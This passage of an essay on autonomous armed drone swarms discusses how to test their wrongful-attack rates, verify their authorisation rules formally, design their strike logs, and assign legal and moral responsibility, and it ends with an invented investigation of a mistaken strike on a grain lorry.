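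*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) proposes three formal test stages for a civil swarm once its designers consider it finished: simulation, trials of the real robots with their operators' controls, and verification and validation of both the single robots and the whole swarm. A failure at any stage sends the design back. The same order suits an armed swarm. Simulation can cover thousands of combinations of losses, but only tests with real radios under real jamming show how long the drones take to detect a lost link.

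### How many clean trials a claim needs

To measure wrongful attacks, testers show the swarm civilian objects on a range, with no live warheads, and count how often it decides to attack. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *N* trials without a single failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

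(1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, and nothing much stronger.

The table applies this to the earlier five-drone example with independent errors. The last column allows ten minutes per trial, day and night.

| Rule | Claimed rate of wrongful attacks | Clean trials needed | Time |
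|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.00116 | About 2,600 | 18 days |
| Four of five | 0.00003 | About 100,000 | Nearly 2 years |
| All five | 0.0000003 | About 10 million | 190 years |

Nobody will run the real-world trials needed to check the figure for unanimity, so it rests on the assumption that the drones err independently. A manufacturer can run ten million simulated trials overnight, but simulated drones share mistakes only if a programmer builds that in.

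Requiring a test run with no failures can also reject a good swarm. A swarm whose true failure rate is exactly 0.00116 would get through 2,600 trials without a failure only one time in twenty, and a swarm with half that rate only about one time in five. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends limiting both the chance of passing a bad system and the chance of failing a good one. For the three-of-five rule, a test of about 17,000 trials that allowed up to 12 failures would still hold a bad swarm's chance of passing to 5%, while a swarm with half the claimed failure rate would pass about four times in five.

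Engineers faced this problem in flight software long before drone swarms. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems in which separately written versions of a program vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for a century and probably never see a joint failure. They would then believe the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it is. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence but can't confirm it at such low failure rates. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would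 have if their failures were independent.

### Getting more from each trial

Short tests can still give strong evidence that a claimed error rate is too low. If the drones share one reading in a fifth of cases, as in the earlier example, the true rate of wrongful attacks under the three-of-five rule is about 0.011, and 300 trials have a 96% chance of producing at least one.

Testers learn more if they record every drone's vote in each trial as well as the group's decision. If the drones' errors were independent, the expected number of objects that fool all five in 2,600 trials would be 0.0008. A single unanimous mistake is therefore enough to discredit the assumption of independence, even if the rule requires only three votes.

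The votes also help in choosing a better model. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which deals with automated driving, suggests a binomial model for redundant sensors if their errors are independent and a beta-binomial model if they aren't. In the beta-binomial model, the error rate varies from one object to the next, so some objects are hard for every sensor. With the same average error rate and correlation of 0.2 as the shared-reading example, this model predicts about 20 wrongful attacks on 990 civilian objects under the three-of-five rule, compared with 10.8 in that example. Under unanimity it predicts about one, compared with 9.9. A reviewer who knows only the correlation can thus misjudge the number of wrongful attacks by a factor of about ten. The manufacturer should therefore report how often none, one, two, three, four and five drones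 were mistaken.

Testers also have to ask which situations their trials cover. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) assesses software that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry on, and draws conclusions about one "slice" of operation at a time, such as dry city streets by day at a certain speed with a certain software version. The bound works the same way for each slice, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply it to subgroups of patients. If testers spread 2,600 clean trials evenly over five kinds of weather, each kind gets 520, and the bound for fog alone is about 0.006, five times the bound for all the trials together.

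The log should separate wrongful attacks from missed targets. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log records only that the software failed, even a cautious assessor can be dangerously optimistic. They add that an intervention can hide whether it was needed, because a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that it had to brake. Similarly, when an operator refuses a request to attack, the log records the refusal, but somebody still has to establish what the object was before counting the request as right or wrong.

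The bound holds for objects that testers draw at random from what the swarm will meet. Suppose one civilian object in 10,000 is a tractor with a long boom, which the swarm nearly always attacks. There is a 77% chance that 2,600 random trials will include no such tractor. The bound remains true on average, but ten of these tractors may be on one road at harvest time, and an enemy who discovers the weakness can place decoys or civilians to exploit it. Testers therefore need a second set of trials in which a separate team tries to fool the swarm. Those trials show what can go wrong, but testers should not use them to calculate an error rate.

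### What a proof can cover

Field tests and simulations cover only particular instances of a swarm's behaviour, as the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) points out. Formal verification can cover every instance, but only within a model.

An engineer first writes the rule as a set of states and permitted steps, for example in the specification language TLA+, and then states a property it must satisfy, such as "no drone attacks without four unexpired votes and a confirmation". A program called a model checker works through every state the modelled swarm can reach. If any state breaks the property, the program prints the steps that led to it. Those steps might show a crashed drone's old vote completing a count of four, which human testers could easily miss.

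A swarm that does nothing satisfies the property "never attacks without four votes", so the engineer should also prove that the swarm can attack when it has permission and that it always disarms after losing its link for long enough.

The number of possible states grows quickly as the model includes more detail. If each of six drones has 12 possible states, covering its vote, its contact with the others and its weapon, the swarm has about three million, which a computer can search. If the model also places each drone on a map of 10,000 squares, the number rises to about 3 × 10³⁰. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) describes one line of research that used models very close to the robots' real programs, where checking was feasible only for fewer than four robots. Researchers have since worked on methods that scale better, but it is still more practical to prove the authorization rule separately,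 without modeling the drones' flight. This works for a counting rule, but it works for an emergent rule only if each drone has a fixed lock on its weapon, which the engineer can verify one drone at a time.

Even after a successful proof, the flight software may not match what the engineer proved, because programmers usually write it by hand from the specification. Running the 2,187 bench cases through both the software and the specification and comparing the answers would catch many differences. The model may also not match the world, and no amount of checking can rule that out. It represents a yes vote but not whether the vote is correct. The proof may assume that the object is a military truck, that at most one drone is faulty and that a clock keeps time, but it can't establish any of these.

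Burak Oktenli's *BLADE-SWARM Governance Node* (2026), an example of this kind of work, describes a layer of software that decides whether a decentralized swarm has the authority to act, even when it is being jammed and some members behave arbitrarily. The release contains a paper, a browser-based simulator, an audit of the simulation, a TLA+ specification and a verification report. Its subjects include certifying that a quorum exists, halting safely and keeping a record that reveals tampering. These subjects are well chosen because they concern the logic of the rule, which is what proof is best suited to checking.

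Oktenli presents the release as simulation and formal modelling only. He does not claim any field tests, trials with live radio or real hardware, or ability to control weapons. A manufacturer who built a swarm on this design would still have to do all the testing described above. A reviewer should also ask which properties the proof covers, for how many drones, and what it assumes about the faulty ones.

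### What a strike record must hold

An investigator can reconstruct a strike only from what the drones and the control station recorded, so engineers have to decide what to log before the swarm flies. In his Lieber Institute article, Oktenli asks for a record of when the sensors agreed, what probability the system assigned to its determination, what drove that determination, when each step happened and whether the determination fluctuated. Winfield and colleagues would also log every robot's position and each intervention by an operator. The table combines these suggestions with the entries a composition rule requires.

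| Entry | What an investigator can work out from it |
|---|---|
| Each drone's finding, its score and the image behind it | Which drones were wrong, and whether they shared a cause |
| Disagreements and scores that changed | Whether there was a warning before the attack |
| Time of every finding, message and order | How old each vote was, and who could still have stopped the attack |
| Active mode, and the event that triggered it | Which rule applied |
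| Members in contact, quorum, threshold and software version | Whether the swarm used the approved rule |
| Source and age of outside data, such as a map of enemy positions | Whether a false report contributed |
| The operator's screen, and every approval, refusal or silence | What the person judged, and on what information |
| Who set or changed each parameter before launch | Which earlier decisions governed the attack |

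Recording the operator's screen is easy to forget, but without it an investigator can't tell what the operator was able to judge.

A drone that strikes its target usually destroys its own log, so it should send a summary to nearby drones before its final approach so that the surviving drones can bring it back. The drones' clocks must also be synchronised. If two clocks differ by two seconds, an investigator may conclude that an order to abort arrived before the attack when it arrived just after. Engineers can make tampering detectable by adding to each log entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. Anyone who alters an old entry must then alter all the later ones, and the altered log will no longer match the copies on other drones.

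Good records could make an autonomous swarm easier to investigate than a platoon of soldiers. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 SIPRI study, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin contrast the "black box" of machine learning with a "glass box" of logs and auditable software. They also expect access to be a problem, because a state may not share its logs with outside investigators. A log of scores also doesn't show why a neural network gave a grain lorry a score of 0.88. To find out why, investigators need the stored image and a copy of the same model to run it through.

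### A consistent record of a false picture

Oktenli warns that a complete, unaltered record can still mislead, because it shows what the drones perceived, whether or not that was accurate. An enemy who distorts a swarm's picture of its surroundings over several weeks can leave all the logs consistent with one another. He considers this plausible in Ukraine, where each side has had months to learn how to deceive the other's sensors.

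Suppose an enemy shifts the swarm's satellite positioning by a further two metres each day. A safety check that looks for jumps of more than ten metres from one day to the next would not detect this. After thirty days, the drones would place everything sixty metres from its true position, and the boundary a commander drew around a village would no longer protect the last row of houses.

A cumulative-sum check, or CUSUM, is meant to catch this. It ignores a small allowance each day, say one metre, and adds up the rest. In this example the sum grows by one metre a day and passes ten metres on the eleventh day. *MAIVA* (2026), another of Oktenli's research prototypes, lists such a check alongside simple thresholds and monitoring for gradual drift. But an enemy who knows the allowance can stay below it, and 0.9 metres a day still adds up to 27 metres in a month. The check also needs a reliable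 reference for the readings, such as a surveyed landmark that the drones photograph on every flight.

Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the inputs as a separate duty from the integrity of the log, and wants records to cover the data the swarm relies on. Oktenli also reports a related point from Richard Moyes, who leads the campaign group Article 36, that decisions based on a system's information stop being meaningful if the people making them don't know where it came from or how current it was. This applies equally to the operator before the strike and the investigator after it.

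### Four difficulties in assigning responsibility

Oktenli bases his account of the responsibility problem on the SIPRI study, which he attributes to Vincent Boulanin alone. He lists four difficulties: how the law applies to autonomous weapons is unsettled, unpredictable software worsens old disputes about blame, many people share the work, and a commander can't easily foresee what the system will do.

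The first three difficulties match the original, but the fourth doesn't. Bo and colleagues discuss unpredictability under the second difficulty. Their fourth is investigation, which covers how to collect and assess evidence and trace conduct to a person or a state. They present it as both a problem and an opportunity, because of the logs.

The difference affects the conclusion. Oktenli argues that only his fourth difficulty is partly an engineering problem and that better hardware can't solve the others. In the original, engineers can address the fourth directly by building the record into the weapon. Bo and colleagues suggest that a weapon whose design prevents a state from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with humanitarian law, and that no state should deploy it. A reviewer can use that as a test and judge a swarm not ready if nobody could fill in the table of entries after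 a strike.

Their third difficulty, the number of people involved, is especially serious in swarms. One team may build the recognition model, another may label its training images, and a third may write the voting software, years apart and for different customers. A commander then changes the parameters, which blurs the line between developer and user. Each of these people may have acted reasonably given what they knew.

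### The responsibility gap

Philosophers describe a deeper problem, which Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns its own behaviour, its makers and users may be unable to foresee or control that behaviour well enough to deserve blame. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers may have warned about its limits, the commander couldn't predict the attack, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths and that using such weapons was therefore wrong.

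The usual reply is that existing law already assigns responsibility. States agreed in 2019 that accountability can't pass to a machine. Under the rules on state responsibility, a state is responsible for breaches by any of its agents, whether a soldier, a procurement official or an officer who approved a setting. Individuals can also face prosecution if they use an autonomous weapon to attack civilians on purpose, or if they launch an attack with one knowing that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm.

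This reply is largely convincing for states. An inquiry can find that an army failed to take feasible precautions without finding one person to blame, although it still has to show that the harm came from a breach rather than an accident. The reply is much weaker for individuals. Bo and colleagues explain that lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, that international law has no agreed definition of the crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not itself an international crime. Developers are even harder to prosecute. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, someone who assists a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and much of a developer's work may happen before the war begins.

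The philosophers' argument also depends on how unpredictable the weapon is. A commander who knows a three-of-five swarm's tested error rates can estimate how many tractors it will attack by mistake, though not which ones. In the shared-reading example, if she sends it out among 990 civilian objects, she should expect about eleven wrongful attacks, so she can't plausibly call the first one a surprise. That knowledge is enough to blame her morally, and probably to discipline her, but whether a court would treat it as guilt is part of the dispute about recklessness. A responsibility gap is more plausible for a swarm that keeps learning in the field, or one whose group behaviour nobody has measured, though even then somebody chose to release a weapon without knowing what it would do.

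### Who answers under each rule

The composition rule affects where an investigator looks first.

| Rule | What the investigator reconstructs | Decisions to examine first |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Every vote, and the causes that mistaken votes share | Who accepted the quorum, the error rates and the shared model |
| Leader | One determination, and the order that followed it | Who named the leader or approved its successor, and who set its limits |
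| Emergent | The movements of every drone, and a range of possible replays | Who approved local interaction as a way to attack, and on what tests |

After a mistaken attack under a counting rule, investigators need to find out why the drones voted wrongly. Identifying the decisive votes doesn't show who was responsible, because machines cast them. There may not even be a decisive vote. If the quorum was three and exactly three of five drones voted yes, the attack depended on each of those votes, but if all five voted yes, any four would have been enough. If a fault in the drones' common model misled them all, the investigator turns to the people who trained, tested and approved it. If three drones made unrelated mistakes, the swarm worked as designed, and the person who accepted the quorum had accepted that this would sometimes happen.

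Oktenli's worry about diffused responsibility therefore applies to the votes but not to the choice of quorum. One person or committee approved the quorum, and the army should have kept a record of the approval.

Oktenli observes that under a leader rule, the question becomes whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do once committed. If an officer believed that one drone would strike and five did, the important mistake may have been in the training manual rather than the leader's camera.

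An emergent attack leaves no group decision to find, but investigators can load the drones' recorded positions into a simulator and rerun the mission, changing one thing at a time. Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers already do this with automated vehicles, recording simulated runs and replaying them with a safety monitor switched on. Because small differences can change what a swarm does, a single replay is weak evidence. If the attack occurs in 400 of 1,000 replays, testers could have found the problem beforehand, and whoever approved the swarm should explain why the testers didn't. If it occurs in only one, the strike looks more like an accident, although an army that has flown a thousand missions should have expected one such attack. The replays depend on the simulator's accuracy, so this evidence will always be weaker than a logged vote.

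### From log to decision in one invented case

Winfield and colleagues knew of no work on how to investigate accidents involving robot swarms, but the three questions they borrow from other fields fit well: what happened, why, and how to stop it from happening again.

Suppose the approved six-drone swarm destroys a grain lorry and kills its driver and his daughter. An army investigator collects the logs from the control station and four surviving drones.

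- 10:14:05. Drone 4 scores the lorry at 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, and votes yes. Fifteen seconds later, ground fire brings it down.
- 10:15:36. Drones 1, 2 and 6 have scored the lorry at 0.88, 0.85 and 0.82. Drones 3 and 5, on the other side of the road, have scored it at 0.41 and 0.37.
- 10:15:37. The software counts four yes votes and sends a request.
- 10:15:43. The operator, Sergeant Haas, approves. Her screen has shown a cropped image and the label "4 of 6" for three seconds.
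- 10:16:05. Drone 2 hits the lorry.

The investigator first checks which mode the swarm was in. The link was intact, so the attack needed four votes and a confirmation, and the log contains both. A hurried investigator would stop here and blame Haas.

One of the four votes was 92 seconds old and came from a drone that no longer existed. According to the approval file, votes expire after 20 seconds. When the investigator replays the log on a test bench with that setting, the software counts three votes and makes no request. With a setting of 120 seconds, it counts four. The software therefore worked as configured, but somebody had changed the expiry setting.

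Before looking for that person, the investigator checks the inputs. A villager's phone video shows the lorry where the drones placed it, and the drones' stored images match the video. Nobody had falsified the inputs. The three live drones that voted yes had all seen the lorry from behind, where a tarpaulin hid the grain.

According to the configuration record, Captain Weiss changed the vote lifetime from 20 to 120 seconds at 05:50 that morning, and he confirms it. Trees along the road kept interrupting the drones' view, the swarm was missing trucks, and the manual described the setting as a way to "improve continuity". He didn't ask a lawyer. The software should have refused to arm the drones with an unapproved setting, but the review had locked only the quorum, the threshold and the number of drones.

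The investigator can now identify Weiss's change at 05:50 as the decision that allowed the attack. The reviewers' failure to lock the setting made that change possible. Haas also made a decision, but she had little chance of making a good one because she had three seconds, a cropped image and no sign that two drones' results conflicted. The investigator should also question the officer who approved that screen.

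Weiss acted for the state, so the state has to answer for whether its forces did everything feasible to verify the target. On these facts, it would struggle to show that they did. Nothing suggests that Weiss meant to hit civilians or knew that he would, so a war-crimes prosecution would probably fail. A disciplinary hearing is more likely. Bo and colleagues stress administrative investigations for cases like this, where the harm comes from several linked failures rather than one person's intent. They also note that critics accuse armies of calling too many such cases regrettable accidents.

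The army then locks the vote lifetime, adds the dissenting scores and a wider image to the operator's screen, and repeats the bench test in which a drone votes yes and disappears. The swarm had passed that test before it entered service, with the vote lifetime set to twenty seconds. If the log had recorded only the vote total, it would have read "four of six, operator approved", and the report would have named only Sergeant Haas.
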